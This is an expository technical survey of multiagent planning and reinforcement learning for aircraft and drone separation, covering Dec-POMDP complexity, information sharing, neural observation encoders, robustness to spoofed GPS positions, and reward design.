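*Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024) explains that a Dec-POMDP becomes a multiagent POMDP if agents can share all their actions and observations perfectly and at no cost. All aircraft then have the same history and can compute the same belief, so each can work out what the others will do. The problem can still be enormous, since ten aircraft with 1,000 possible local states each have $10^{30}$ joint states.

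Aircraft meet this condition only partly. ADS-B does not transmit what an aircraft has detected nearby or which manoeuvre it has just chosen. Messages can also get lost, and the sending aircraft gets no confirmation that another aircraft received its last report.

A fixed delay is more realistic. If every aircraft learns everything the others observed and did, but one step late, its only private information is its latest observation. In the counting example, it must choose one of 3 actions for each of 10 observations, which gives $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible rules per step. Longer gaps make the problem much harder. Bernstein and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm for agents that share information every $K$ steps, whose number of states grows doubly exponentially with $K$.

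Liu and Zhang (2023) show in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* that sharing needs a second condition, observability. This means that any two different beliefs about the state must lead to measurably different probabilities for the pooled observations. With sharing or observability alone, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard. With both, and a suitable sharing pattern such as the one-step delay, their algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

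Traffic may satisfy the observability condition in some respects and violate it in others. The condition applies to the agents' pooled observations, so an intruder's planned turn does not violate it if the intruder is one of the agents, because its flight plan is then among those observations. Wind that no aircraft has yet encountered does violate the condition if it is part of the state.

The shared objective requires the best joint policy, not just an equilibrium. With a one-step delay, Liu and Zhang can compute a nearly optimal joint policy in quasi-polynomial time only if each agent's movement, observations and part of the reward depend solely on its own local state and action. Aircraft separation does not meet this condition, because a proximity penalty depends on the positions of two aircraft.

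With two agents, the further condition is unnecessary if the first immediately receives everything the second observes, and the second receives the first's observations one step late. A crewed aircraft that broadcasts ADS-B to a drone resembles this arrangement, but the broadcast contains only part of what the crew observe.

Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, model a case between full sharing of information and none, in which communication links work only some of the time, depending on the state and the agents' actions. The problem remains NEXP-complete because it includes the case in which the links never work. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, likewise found that communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class they studied.

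Occasional information sharing can still be very valuable. Al-Husseini and colleagues simulated aircraft and boats taking patients to hospital. With seven decisions, the best policy scored 3.27 without communication, 6.36 with intermittent links and 6.62 with full sharing. The benefit also depends on where the links work. In a five-decision test with planetary rovers, beacons at drill sites gave the full benefit of central control, while beacons at survey sites gave none.

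### Aircraft that move independently

*Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) considers agents whose movements do not affect each other. If $z^i$ is the local state of agent $i$, which that agent observes exactly, transition independence means

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_i p^i(z'^i \mid z^i, a^i).$$

The agents can still have a joint reward, such as a penalty when two of them are close together. Observations must also be independent, so an agent learns nothing about the others from what it observes. Its history is then no more useful than its current local state, and a table can replace the policy tree. With 10 local states and three decisions, the table has at most 30 entries, and there are about $2 \times 10^{14}$ policies per aircraft instead of $10^{53}$. A fourth decision adds only ten entries. Goldman and Zilberstein identify classes of decentralised problems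 with complexities ranging from NEXP down to P.

The drones that Zongo and colleagues simulate move almost independently, because their equations of motion contain no terms for other drones. Removing two drones after a near mid-air collision (NMAC) breaks this independence, as would random gusts that affect several drones at once.

Requiring independent observations is a bigger problem, because onboard separation relies on observing other aircraft. The theory fits aircraft that follow a plan made in advance, each choosing its speed based on its own position and the time. This kind of planning is closer to strategic conflict management than to separation provision.

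*Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) relaxes the assumption that agents move independently. It lets other agents change an agent's transition probabilities by up to a bound $\delta$. This bound would be small in ordinary flight, but not if the simulator removes aircraft after an NMAC, because another aircraft's position can then determine whether the ownship remains in the simulation.

### Influence that fades with distance

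An aircraft 100 kilometres away rarely affects the ownship's next manoeuvre. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, prove a similar result for agents on a fixed network, where each agent's next state depends only on itself and its neighbours. Each agent acts on its current local state, which may include its neighbours' states. The agents aim to maximise the average of their individual rewards.

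Let $Q_i$ be the expected return of agent $i$, given the present states and actions of all agents. Changing the states and actions of agents more than $\kappa$ links away changes $Q_i$ by at most

$$\frac{\bar{r}}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{\kappa+1},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the largest possible reward. Influence travels one link per time step, so discounting has already reduced a distant agent's effect by the time it arrives. A learning algorithm can therefore estimate $Q_i$ from nearby agents alone.

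This guarantee is weak with the discount factors used in air traffic studies. The bound falls to 1 per cent of the largest possible return only at 458 links when $\gamma = 0.99$, and at 20 links when $\gamma = 0.8$. Qu and colleagues prove a faster decay for systems in which each agent's local state soon stops depending on its starting value. Their result may not help much with aircraft on fixed routes, because an aircraft that slows down can stay late for the rest of its flight. The actual influence may fade much faster than the bound, but that would need to be measured in simulated traffic.

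The fixed network also fits air traffic poorly, because aircraft keep changing neighbours. Qu and colleagues' traffic example avoids this problem by treating road links as the agents and the vehicles on each link as its state. Route segments could be the agents in air traffic, but each segment would then make decisions for all the aircraft on it, so separation would no longer be handled on board.

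Even when all the conditions hold, the algorithm is only guaranteed to get close to a stationary point, where small changes to the policy bring no improvement. A much better policy may exist. Later work, including *Causality Meets Locality* (2025), has kept the idea of fading influence. According to *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020), this idea requires further conditions without discounting.

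### What solvers can handle

Al-Husseini and colleagues also tested the limits of exact solvers on small benchmark problems, using a desktop processor and 16 GB of memory. In one of these, Dec-Tiger, two agents choose between two doors, one of which hides a tiger. They can listen for the tiger first, but neither knows what the other has heard.

| Benchmark | Decisions | Decentralised: value | Decentralised: time | Centralised: value | Centralised: time |
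|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 271 s | 60.51 | under 1 s |
| FireFighting | 5 | −7.07 | 29 s | −6.98 | 37 s |
| BoxPushing | 5 | 107.73 | out of memory | 109.09 | 1 s |
| Medical evacuation | 8 | 8.03 | 156 s | 10.88 | 1 s |

Solving Dec-Tiger took 6 seconds with nine decisions and 271 seconds with ten. Decentralisation isn't always a major disadvantage. In FireFighting, sharing information barely improves the result and doesn't make it faster to compute.

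Peralez and colleagues solve larger problems by having the planner choose one agent's decision rule at a time instead of all of them at once, though the agents still act simultaneously. Within an hour per problem, their method handled two agents with 100 decisions and up to seven agents with 10. It matched the exact value for ten decisions in Dec-Tiger. However, its guarantee of near-optimality holds only as running time grows without limit, so it doesn't cover the policy found after an hour.

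Air traffic studies involve far larger problems. Ten one-second decisions would not cover the 15-second approach to the crossing in the earlier example, and the simulations of Sharifi and colleagues run for 360 steps. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) offers a solver for larger problems in which the main uncertainty is about the initial state. It could suit problems where an intruder's flight plan is unknown, but not those with random wind or GPS errors.

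Sinha and colleagues give each agent a limited memory and improve one agent's policy at a time. The method runs in time polynomial in the size of the model, but it guarantees only an equilibrium, possibly an inferior one.

One method looks for better solutions by starting with an optimistic objective, which gives extra weight to high returns. In one example, two agents receive 2 points if both choose the first action, 6 if both choose the second and −10 if they differ. If both start by choosing the first action 90 per cent of the time, improving the ordinary expected return leads them to the 2-point outcome, while the optimistic objective leads them to the 6-point one. The algorithm then gradually returns to the ordinary expected return, so the final objective is unchanged.

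## What each aircraft observes

Most neural networks in air traffic studies choose actions from the current observation alone, although an ideal policy would use the whole history. The observation is a short list of numbers about the ownship and the aircraft around it. If two traffic situations produce the same numbers, the network responds to both the same way.

### Ownship and intruder features

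Each aircraft's observation has one part for the ownship and one for each intruder. Most studies choose features from a small set. *Using Relative State Transformer Models for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2023) simulated 20 aircraft that could change heading and speed in open airspace. *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden, 2023) simulated air taxis that could change speed and altitude in corridors over New York City.

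| Study | Ownship features | Features of each intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Brittain and colleagues (2020) | distance to goal, speed, acceleration, route, separation minimum | distance to goal, speed, acceleration, route, distance from ownship, distance of each aircraft to the intersection |
| Aziz and Wei | airspeed, difference from desired speed | distance to the separation and NMAC thresholds, bearing, whether separation is lost, radial and tangential velocity |
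| Groot and colleagues (2023) | speed, angle between track and destination | relative position and velocity, distance |
| Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden | heading, altitude, speeds, accelerations, time of day, previous action, next five waypoints | relative heading and altitude, bearing, distance, speeds, accelerations, previous action, next five waypoints |

Most of these studies give an intruder's position relative to the ownship. Groot and colleagues tested how much this matters by training one network with map coordinates and another of the same kind with coordinates centred on the ownship and aligned with its direction of flight. Both networks received data on the three closest aircraft. At best, an aircraft with map coordinates spent 4.85 time steps per episode within 5 nautical miles of another, compared with 0.40 for an aircraft with relative coordinates. Aircraft that flew straight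 to their destinations spent 20.11 time steps.

Relative coordinates stay the same when a whole encounter moves or rotates, so the network can apply what it learned from one encounter to the same encounter in another place or orientation.

### One encounter in numbers

Suppose an air taxi is flying east at 100 knots and its preferred speed is 110 knots. An intruder 8 nautical miles further east and 6 nautical miles further north is flying south at 90 knots, towards the taxi's path. Aziz and Wei's formulas describe this encounter with nine numbers.

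| Feature | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ownship airspeed | given | 100 knots |
| Difference from desired speed | 110 − 100 | 10 knots |
| Distance to loss of separation | 10 − 5 | 5 nautical miles |
| Distance to NMAC | 10 − 0.08 | 9.92 nautical miles |
| Sine of relative bearing | 6 / 10 | 0.6 |
| Cosine of relative bearing | 8 / 10 | 0.8 |
| Separation lost | 10 is more than 5 | 0 (no) |
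| Radial velocity | 0.8 × (−100) + 0.6 × (−90) | −134 knots |
| Tangential velocity | −0.6 × (−100) + 0.8 × (−90) | −12 knots |

The two distances always differ by the same amount, and the network could compute from either whether separation is lost. Aziz and Wei still include the yes-or-no feature so that the network can easily use the other features differently once separation is lost.

The relative bearing is the direction of the intruder as seen from the ownship, here 37 degrees to the left of straight ahead. In degrees, the bearing would jump from 359 to 0 when an intruder crosses the ownship's nose, although its direction has barely changed, whereas the sine and cosine change smoothly. The network needs both because a sine of 0.6 could mean either 37 degrees or 143 degrees, which is behind the ownship.

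The last two features split the relative velocity, which is the intruder's velocity minus the ownship's. Radial velocity is the part along the line between the two aircraft, and a negative value means that they are getting closer. Tangential velocity is the part across that line. If it is zero while the radial velocity is negative, the aircraft are on course to collide. Here it is small, so they would pass close to each other. If neither changes speed, their smallest distance will be

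$$10 \times \frac{12}{\sqrt{134^2 + 12^2}} \approx 0.9 \text{ nautical miles.}$$

They would lose separation in about two and a quarter minutes, but there would be no NMAC.

Brittain and colleagues would describe the same encounter by each aircraft's speed and distance to the intersection. The intruder is 6 nautical miles away and will arrive in 4 minutes, before the ownship, which is 8 nautical miles away and will take 4.8 minutes. They store both distances with the intruder's features because a route can have many intersections, and the relevant one depends on the intruder.

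In a sector with fixed routes, the route number and the distance to the goal together show where an aircraft is and the rest of its path. However, a route number means nothing in another sector. Brittain and colleagues trained a network in one sector, then on a mixture of three. It needed 908 more episodes to reach a perfect average score over 150 episodes, while a new network needed 37,172. Experience therefore carried over well, although the mixture included the sector the network already knew.

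### Handling a varying number of intruders

A fully connected network has a fixed number of inputs, so one solution is to include only the closest few intruders. In *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, Brittain and Wei (2019) let each aircraft observe the three closest intruders. They first excluded aircraft on routes that did not conflict with the ownship's and aircraft on conflicting routes that had already passed the intersection. Training did not converge well without this filter.

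*A Deep Ensemble Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Air Traffic Control* (2020) also uses the nearest aircraft within a given radius. It adds two 3×3 grids, one covering a large area and the other a smaller area around the ownship. Such grids can summarise traffic that the list of nearest aircraft leaves out.

An intruder due at an intersection at the same time as the ownship matters more than a closer one that will clear it well before the ownship arrives. Sharifi and colleagues therefore consider only intruders that will reach the next bottleneck before the ownship, so the aircraft behind is responsible for keeping its distance.

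A recurrent network can take in every intruder by reading them one after another and updating a summary of fixed length. The usual type is a long short-term memory network (LSTM). After the $k$-th intruder, its internal summary is

$$c_k = f_k \odot c_{k-1} + i_k \odot \tilde{c}_k,$$

where $\tilde{c}_k$ is the new information and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The gates $f_k$ and $i_k$ contain values between 0 and 1 that determine how much old information to keep and how much new information to add. If $f_k$ were always 0.8, only 13 per cent of the first intruder's contribution would remain after ten intruders. The order therefore matters, and designers often put the closest intruder last. Despite its name, the LSTM has no memory of earlier moments here, because it reads a sequence of aircraft at a single moment.

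Attention avoids the need for an order. In the version that Brittain and colleagues use, each intruder receives a score based on its own features $h_j$ and the ownship's features $s$, both after some initial processing:

$$\text{score}_j = s^\top W h_j, \qquad \eta_j = \frac{e^{\text{score}_j}}{\sum_k e^{\text{score}_k}}, \qquad c = \sum_j \eta_j h_j.$$

Training sets the weights in the matrix $W$. If three intruders have scores of 2, 1 and 0, they receive 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the attention. The summary $c$ is their weighted average, so three intruders with identical features would give the same summary as one. This kind of attention is therefore poor at counting aircraft.

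Aziz and Wei use a transformer that turns the ownship and each intruder into a token, a list of 128 numbers. In each layer, every token attends to all the tokens, including itself, and the ownship token from the last layer determines the speed advisory. The ownship token's attention to itself tends to shrink as more intruders appear, which gives the network some indication of their number. The transformer also works with no intruders.

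In principle, a transformer can also compare intruders with each other, for example to recognise that one will have to slow down for another. This needs at least two layers, because in the first layer the ownship token attends to the intruder tokens before they contain any information about each other. Aloor and colleagues instead use an interaction graph that represents what is near each aircraft.

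### Which encoder works best

Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025) tested six encoders on the same task in *Comparing attention-based methods with long short-term memory for state encoding*. Twenty aircraft flew through randomly shaped sectors of about 10,000 square kilometres and could change heading and speed. An intrusion occurred when two aircraft were less than 5 nautical miles apart.

Three of the encoders used attention. Dot-product attention computes its scores by multiplying ownship and intruder features, while additive attention adds them. Context-aware attention is a variant of additive attention in which the information taken from each intruder also depends on the ownship.

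| Encoder | Best return | Fewest intrusions | Training time per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive attention | −2.23 | 0.61 | 13.8 s |
| Context-aware attention | −2.40 | 0.62 | 15.2 s |
| LSTM, closest intruder last | −2.41 | 0.65 | 62.7 s |
| Dot-product attention | −2.95 | 1.10 | 11.7 s |
| LSTM, random order | −8.16 | 2.47 | 62.7 s |
| LSTM, closest intruder first | −8.56 | 2.40 | 62.7 s |

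Reversing the order of the intruders made the LSTM's intrusions almost four times as frequent. The table comes from one training run per encoder, so the top three are too close to rank. With three runs for each type of attention, additive attention again did better than dot-product attention in almost every case.

Groot and colleagues had expected this because the dot product of two perpendicular vectors is zero, even though aircraft on perpendicular paths can collide. That argument applies to raw features, but the encoder they tested first multiplies the features by learned weights, so it can give an intruder on a perpendicular path a high score.

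Earlier comparisons gave conflicting results on whether attention or an LSTM works better, and in some settings the simplest encoder beats both. In the 2023 study by Groot and colleagues, a simple network that received data on only the three closest aircraft had 0.40 time steps of intrusion per aircraft, while a transformer that received data on all other aircraft had 0.77. Both used relative features. The simple network reached its best result after 1,213 training episodes and the transformer after 9,380, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

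### The 2020 sector tests

Brittain and colleagues introduced their attention network to replace an LSTM and a network that received information about the five closest intruders. In each episode, 30 Airbus A320s entered a sector with crossing routes, and each aircraft chose whether to change speed every 12 seconds. An aircraft succeeded if it left the sector without coming within 3 nautical miles of another, a loss of separation that the study calls a conflict.

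The researchers trained each network for 100,000 episodes in each of three sectors, then tested it on another 200. The table gives the mean number of successful aircraft out of 30.

| Encoder | Sector A | Sector B | Sector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 29.99 | 30 | 30 |
| LSTM, sorted by distance | 29.95 | 29.61 | 29.57 |
| Five closest by distance | 29.88 | 29.93 | 28.76 |
| Random actions | 17.77 | 10.36 | 17.45 |

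The mean of 29.99 and standard deviation of 0.141 correspond to a single episode in which two aircraft lost separation. With the network given the five closest intruders, about 4 per cent of all aircraft in sector C lost separation. Brittain and colleagues also tried choosing or sorting intruders by time to the intersection, which improved some results and worsened others.

The attention network also learned faster. In sector A, it took 3,994 training episodes to reach a perfect average score over 150 episodes, compared with 35,459 for the network given the five closest aircraft and 80,398 for the LSTM. In sector C, only the attention network reached a perfect average.

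The encoder may not explain the whole difference, because the new system also had a different reward and collected 30 episodes in parallel before each update, compared with five in earlier versions. The trained network kept its success rate when the researchers raised the number of aircraft from 10 to 100, but the intervals between arrivals stayed the same, so the stream of traffic became longer without becoming denser.

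### A transformer in unfamiliar airspace

Aziz and Wei wanted a policy that would work in airspace it had not seen during training. They trained it in a circular sector with a radius of about 30 nautical miles, where two routes crossed at a random angle. Each episode had 1 to 20 air taxis, which entered 1 to 20 minutes apart and had desired speeds of 60 to 120 knots.

Training used PPO with eight simulations in parallel and covered about 75 days of traffic in 200 updates. The researchers compared transformers with one, two and three layers, training each three times from different random starting points. They then tested the policies in the training layout and in three new ones:

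- three routes merging at one point (Case a);
- the same kind of merge followed by a four-way intersection (Case b);
- random routes, each with one random waypoint along the way (Case c), as a stand-in for unstructured airspace.

The first two layouts were rotated at random. The results are averages over 1,000 test episodes. Time in loss of separation is the total for all pairs of aircraft in an episode.

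| | Attention alone | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMACs per episode, overall | 0.027 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.037 |
| Time near desired speed, overall | 57% | 70% | 65% | 72% |
| Loss of separation, training layout | 2,191 s | 1,016 s | 1,874 s | 899 s |
| Loss of separation, Case a | 225 s | 30 s | 273 s | 713 s |
| Loss of separation, Case b | 556 s | 97 s | 462 s | 599 s |
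| Loss of separation, Case c | 1,486 s | 1,569 s | 2,002 s | 1,654 s |

The one-layer transformer gave the best combination of results, with slightly more NMACs than the two-layer version but much less time in loss of separation. Aziz and Wei suggest that the deeper networks may have needed more training or optimised too heavily for the reward for flying near the desired speed.

Most of the overall gap in NMACs between the one-layer transformer and attention alone comes from the training layout, where attention alone had 0.081 NMACs per episode and the transformer had 0.005. Averaged over the three new layouts, attention alone had 0.009 and the transformer about 0.001. The transformer was still safer by this measure, but its benefit in unfamiliar airspace was smaller than in the overall figures.

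It's also unclear which part of the design helped. With only one layer, comparisons between intruders can't influence the advisory, so the improvement must come from something else. Aziz and Wei suggest the ownship token and running several attention calculations in parallel, but say this needs further investigation. They did not test the polar features separately either.

In Case c, aircraft using the one-layer transformer spent 1,569 seconds per episode in loss of separation, 52 times as long as in Case a and 16 times as long as in Case b. Using attention alone was slightly better. Some random routes would have required every aircraft to hover, and changing speed is often a poor way to resolve a conflict between aircraft on nearly parallel or opposite tracks.

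Differences in desired speed, as well as unstructured routes, may have contributed to the high time in loss of separation in Case c. All aircraft in Cases a and b had a desired speed of 110 knots, but desired speeds varied among aircraft in Case c and in the training layout, so faster aircraft could catch up with slower ones. Time in loss of separation was also high in the training layout, even though it had only two routes.

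### What the current observation leaves out

An aircraft with a limited observation range cannot observe some traffic that will matter later. With the 500-metre range that Zongo and colleagues use, two drones approaching an intersection at right angles at 20 m/s first observe each other about 18 seconds before they would collide. That leaves time to change speed, but the next drone on the other route is usually still out of range, because drones enter each route at least 30 seconds, or 600 metres, apart. The ownship may therefore slow down for one drone and end up in conflict with the next.

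Groot and colleagues (2025) point out that observing only a fixed number of intruders makes the problem partially observable, and that encoders which take in all intruders avoid this. But these encoders capture only what the features describe, and the positions and velocities of all aircraft still don't reveal where those aircraft will turn.

Consider the air taxi from the worked example again, with the same intruder 8 nautical miles to the east and 6 to the north. There are two possible situations:

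- The intruder's route continues south across the ownship's path. The ownship has to slow to about 38 knots to keep 5 nautical miles away.
- The intruder's route turns east after half a nautical mile and then runs parallel to the ownship's path, 5.5 nautical miles from it. The ownship can speed up to its desired 110 knots.

All nine numbers are the same in both situations, so Aziz and Wei's policy has to respond the same way. Memory wouldn't help if the intruder has flown the same straight line so far in both. It would help to add a route number, as in the 2020 study, or the intruder's next waypoints, as in the work of Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden. ADS-B position reports don't contain these waypoints, so aircraft would need another way to share their flight plans.

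The ownship could also wait 20 seconds to see whether the intruder turns. If the intruder does not turn, the ownship would then have to slow to about 34 knots instead of 38, ignoring the time it takes to slow down. A policy can learn that waiting is worthwhile if intruders often turn in the training traffic. Aziz and Wei trained on two straight routes, where intruders never turned, and then tested on layouts where they did. This may be another reason for the poor results in Case c.

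Memory helps when past behaviour reveals what an aircraft is doing. Suppose one intruder has been flying at 90 knots for a minute, while another has just slowed from 110 to 90 knots in four seconds. They may look identical to the ownship now, but the second is probably giving way and about to slow further. Including acceleration in the observation would distinguish them, as would remembering the previous observation.

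None of the networks described here uses a series of observations, although some include the previous action. An LSTM or a transformer could instead process recent observations in sequence. *Bi-directional Recurrence Improves Transformer in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that, on other partially observable tasks, adding a recurrent unit to a transformer improved average performance by at least 87 per cent over existing methods across 23 test environments. This would need to be tested separately for aircraft separation, because a current observation that includes velocities and accelerations already contains much of the information in a short history.

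### False positions

An observation can also be wrong. Zongo and colleagues study drones whose GPS positions are inaccurate because buildings reflect the signals or an attacker sends false ones. They model this as a game between the drones and an adversary. At each step, the adversary replaces the correct observation with a false one with probability $R$.

The adversary can change every number in the observation by up to a bound $\kappa$. The bounds include 60 metres in position along each axis, 2 m/s in speed and 5 degrees in heading. The adversary can shift the ownship and an intruder in opposite directions, so their relative position can be wrong by 120 metres along each axis, or 170 metres in a straight line. This is more than the 100-metre threshold for a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

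Training against the worst false observation would normally require a search at every step. Zongo and colleagues replace the search with a formula. It uses the critic's estimate $V(S)$ of the value of a state $S$:

1. Start from the true state and calculate how much $V$ would change if each number in it increased slightly. These rates of change form the gradient $\nabla V(S)$.
2. For each number, check whether increasing or decreasing it would lower $V$.
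3. Move each number in that direction by the full amount that its bound allows.

The false observation is therefore

$$\Xi^\star = S - \kappa \odot \text{sign}(\nabla V(S)).$$

Suppose $V$ is −2 and the adversary can change three numbers. Moving an intruder one metre east would raise $V$ by 0.004, moving it one metre north would lower $V$ by 0.002, and increasing its speed by 1 m/s would lower $V$ by 0.05. The adversary reports the intruder 60 metres too far west, 60 metres too far north and 2 m/s too fast. The estimated value falls by $60 \times 0.004 + 60 \times 0.002 + 2 \times 0.05 = 0.46$, to −2.46.

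The formula gives the exact minimum if $V$ changes at a constant rate within the permitted range. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most $L_V$, the error in the estimated minimum is at most $\frac{L_V}{2}\lVert\kappa\rVert^2$. The gradient of the critic used in the study can jump, so Zongo and colleagues also give a bound based on how much the gradient changes within the permitted range.

The formula selects the lowest-value observation, meaning the one that would be worst if it were true, so it tends to make traffic look more dangerous than it is. This isn't necessarily the most harmful observation, because an attacker who wanted a collision might instead make an approaching intruder look far away. To find the worst case for safety, the adversary would have to minimise the value of the true state after the drone has acted on the false observation. The study uses this value in one of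 its theoretical bounds, but not to generate false observations.

### Training against false positions

Zongo and colleagues first trained a baseline policy with correct observations. They then trained a second policy with false observations, generating the errors with the baseline's critic and values of $R$ from 0 to 0.5. They added two penalties to this training, one for responding differently to true and false observations of the same state, and one for departing from the baseline's responses to true observations.

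In tests over 100 episodes, the two policies performed similarly when there were no errors. The baseline had almost no near mid-air collisions (NMACs) up to an $R$ of about 0.25, and the robust policy had almost none up to about 0.35. At $R = 0.95$, the baseline had about 18 NMACs per episode and the robust policy had about 5.

Both penalties were necessary. Without the penalty that kept the policy close to the baseline, many NMACs occurred even when all observations were correct, and performance fell sharply without the other penalty once $R$ exceeded about 0.5.

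The study also proves that the expected loss of return due to false observations is at most

$$\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}.$$

Here $Q_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of an expected return, and $B$ is an upper bound on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's responses to true and false observations. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical.

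With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 0.35$, the bound is about $35\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}$. Two expected returns cannot differ by more than $2Q_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if $B$ is below about 0.0017. The bound applies to the loss of return, which combines safety with the penalty for changing speed, and does not limit the number of NMACs.

Errors in the model are independent from one second to the next, which makes them easier to withstand. At $R = 0.35$, the chance that a given run of five observations is entirely false is only about 0.5 per cent, so a drone soon gets a correct one. A real attacker can instead shift the reported position gradually to make the movement look plausible. Zongo and colleagues expect their policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent. Memory could help a drone reject sudden jumps in position, but a gradual shift would be harder to detect.

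The only comparison was with the baseline, so the results show that training with false observations helps, but not that the formula works better than searching for the worst case or adding random noise.

### Late and missing reports

The simulations of Zongo and colleagues assume that all reports arrive at the same time, with no delays or lost messages. At 20 m/s, a position report that is three seconds old is wrong by 60 metres, as much as the largest GPS error along one axis. If the ownship knows the report's age, it can correct most of this error by assuming that the intruder has kept its speed. Even if the intruder has accelerated by 2.57 m/s in each of the three seconds, the remaining error on a straight route is about 15 metres. None of the feature lists above includes a report's age, so this correction would have to happen before the network receives its input.

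Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden tested noisy and missing information. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.0001 degrees in latitude and longitude (about 10 metres) and 100 feet in altitude, equal to their vertical threshold for a near mid-air collision (NMAC). They measured safety by the risk ratio, the probability of an NMAC with the policy divided by the probability without it. Their new training algorithm achieved a lower risk ratio with noisy positions than an extended version of the 2020 system did with perfect ones.

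In another test, some aircraft received no information about intruders for their entire flight. The risk ratio rose as the share of these aircraft grew, though less with the new algorithm than with the older one. This test represents a failed receiver more than occasional lost messages, since an aircraft that missed a message could still use the last report it received.

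## Individual rewards and the shared objective

In most studies each aircraft receives its own reward, while the designer wants the highest expected total reward across all aircraft. These objectives usually agree when only two aircraft meet, but they can conflict when a manoeuvre affects aircraft outside the encounter.

### The parts of an individual reward

Most individual rewards combine some of four terms: a penalty for being close to an intruder, a much larger penalty for an NMAC or a loss of separation, a cost for manoeuvring, and a term for speed or progress. Zongo and colleagues use the first three. At each one-second step, drone $i$ receives

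$$r_i = \sum_{j \neq i} q(d_{ij}) + g(u_i),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance to intruder $j$ in metres and $g(u_i)$ is the cost of changing speed. The distance penalty is

$$q(d) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d > 500 \\ -0.1 + 0.0002\,d & \text{if } 100 < d \le 500 \\ -0.1 + 0.0002\,d - 1 & \text{if } d \le 100. \end{cases}$$

An intruder therefore contributes 0 at 500 metres, −0.04 at 300 metres and −1.08 at 100 metres, a distance that counts as an NMAC. A drone with one intruder at 300 metres and another at 450 metres receives −0.05. Changing speed subtracts another 0.001.

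The distance penalty can make an early manoeuvre worthwhile even if no NMAC would have followed. Suppose a drone is 400 metres behind another and slows down by 2.57 m/s. The gap is 2.57 metres wider after one second and 5.14 metres wider after two, which reduces the distance penalty by 0.0005 and then 0.0010. Within two seconds, these reductions have offset the penalty for the manoeuvre.

Zongo and colleagues want drones to make efficient progress, but their reward has no term for it. A drone that has slowed down incurs another penalty for returning to its cruising speed, and it gets no reward for arriving early. Other studies design their rewards differently.

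| Study | Distance penalty | NMAC or loss of separation | Manoeuvre cost | Speed or progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zongo and colleagues | 0 to 0.08, for every intruder within 500 m | 1 more within 100 m | 0.001 | none |
| Brittain and Wei | 0.05 to 0.085, for the closest intruder if it is 3 to 10 nautical miles away | 1 within 3 nautical miles | none | none |
| Sharifi and colleagues | 0 to 0.1, within 500 m | 1 within 100 m | 0.0001, plus 0.00001 if the action differs from the last one | costs 0.0001 per step; earns 0.1 on arrival |
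| Aziz and Wei | grows as a predicted loss of separation gets closer, and again within 5 nautical miles | 100 in an NMAC | none | positive reward near the desired speed |

Sharifi and colleagues also penalise a drone by 0.001 per step when its speed is within about 5 m/s of the minimum, so that it doesn't get stuck, and by 0.0001 when its speed is close to the maximum. Under Aziz and Wei's reward, an aircraft with a predicted conflict receives the penalty and loses the speed reward it would otherwise have received.

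The ratio between the reward terms matters more than their absolute size, because multiplying an entire reward by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged. A small error in one coefficient can turn a penalty into a reward. Brittain and Wei's distance term is $-0.1 + 0.005\,d$, with $d$ in nautical miles, but Brittain and colleagues (2020) give the coefficient as 0.05. With that value, an aircraft would gain 0.4 points from an intruder just inside 10 nautical miles and nothing from one just outside, so it would benefit from staying near other traffic. They describe the term as a penalty, so 0.05 is probably a misprint.

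### Adding up the rewards

Suppose that every intruder in range brings a penalty and that both aircraft in a pair receive the same one. The total over all aircraft is then

$$\sum_i r_i = 2\sum_{i<j} q(d_{ij}) + \sum_i g(u_i).$$

The total reward counts each pair twice, once for each aircraft, but counts each manoeuvre penalty only once. Widening a gap benefits both aircraft, while only the one that manoeuvres is penalised. When the drone in the example above slows down, each drone saves 0.0005 per second. The drone that slowed down therefore takes two seconds to recover its 0.001 penalty, while the two drones together recover it in one.

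If a manoeuvre saves each of two aircraft $s$ points and takes $c$ points from the one that performs it, it raises that aircraft's own reward only if $s > c$, but it raises the total reward if $2s > c$. An aircraft that maximises its own reward will therefore skip manoeuvres that would benefit the team when $c$ is between $s$ and $2s$.

If a designer writes a team reward directly as −1 for each pair in an NMAC, manoeuvre penalties have twice as much weight relative to the NMAC penalty as they would in a sum of individual rewards where each of the two aircraft loses 1 point. *Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution with Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (Isufaj, Omeri and Piera, 2021) uses such a sum. Each drone loses 1 point, before weighting, for every conflict it is in. Three drones that are all in conflict with one another lose 2 points each, so the team loses 6 points for three conflicts.

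The identity is exact only if the penalties are mutual. Zongo and colleagues include at most five intruders per drone, so in a dense cluster one drone may be penalised for a second drone that is not penalised for the first.

With Brittain and Wei's reward, this can happen with three aircraft, because only the closest intruder affects an aircraft's reward. Suppose A, B and C are flying in a line, with 4 nautical miles between A and B and 5 between B and C. C loses 0.075 points because B is its closest intruder. B's closest intruder is A, so B's reward does not depend on C.

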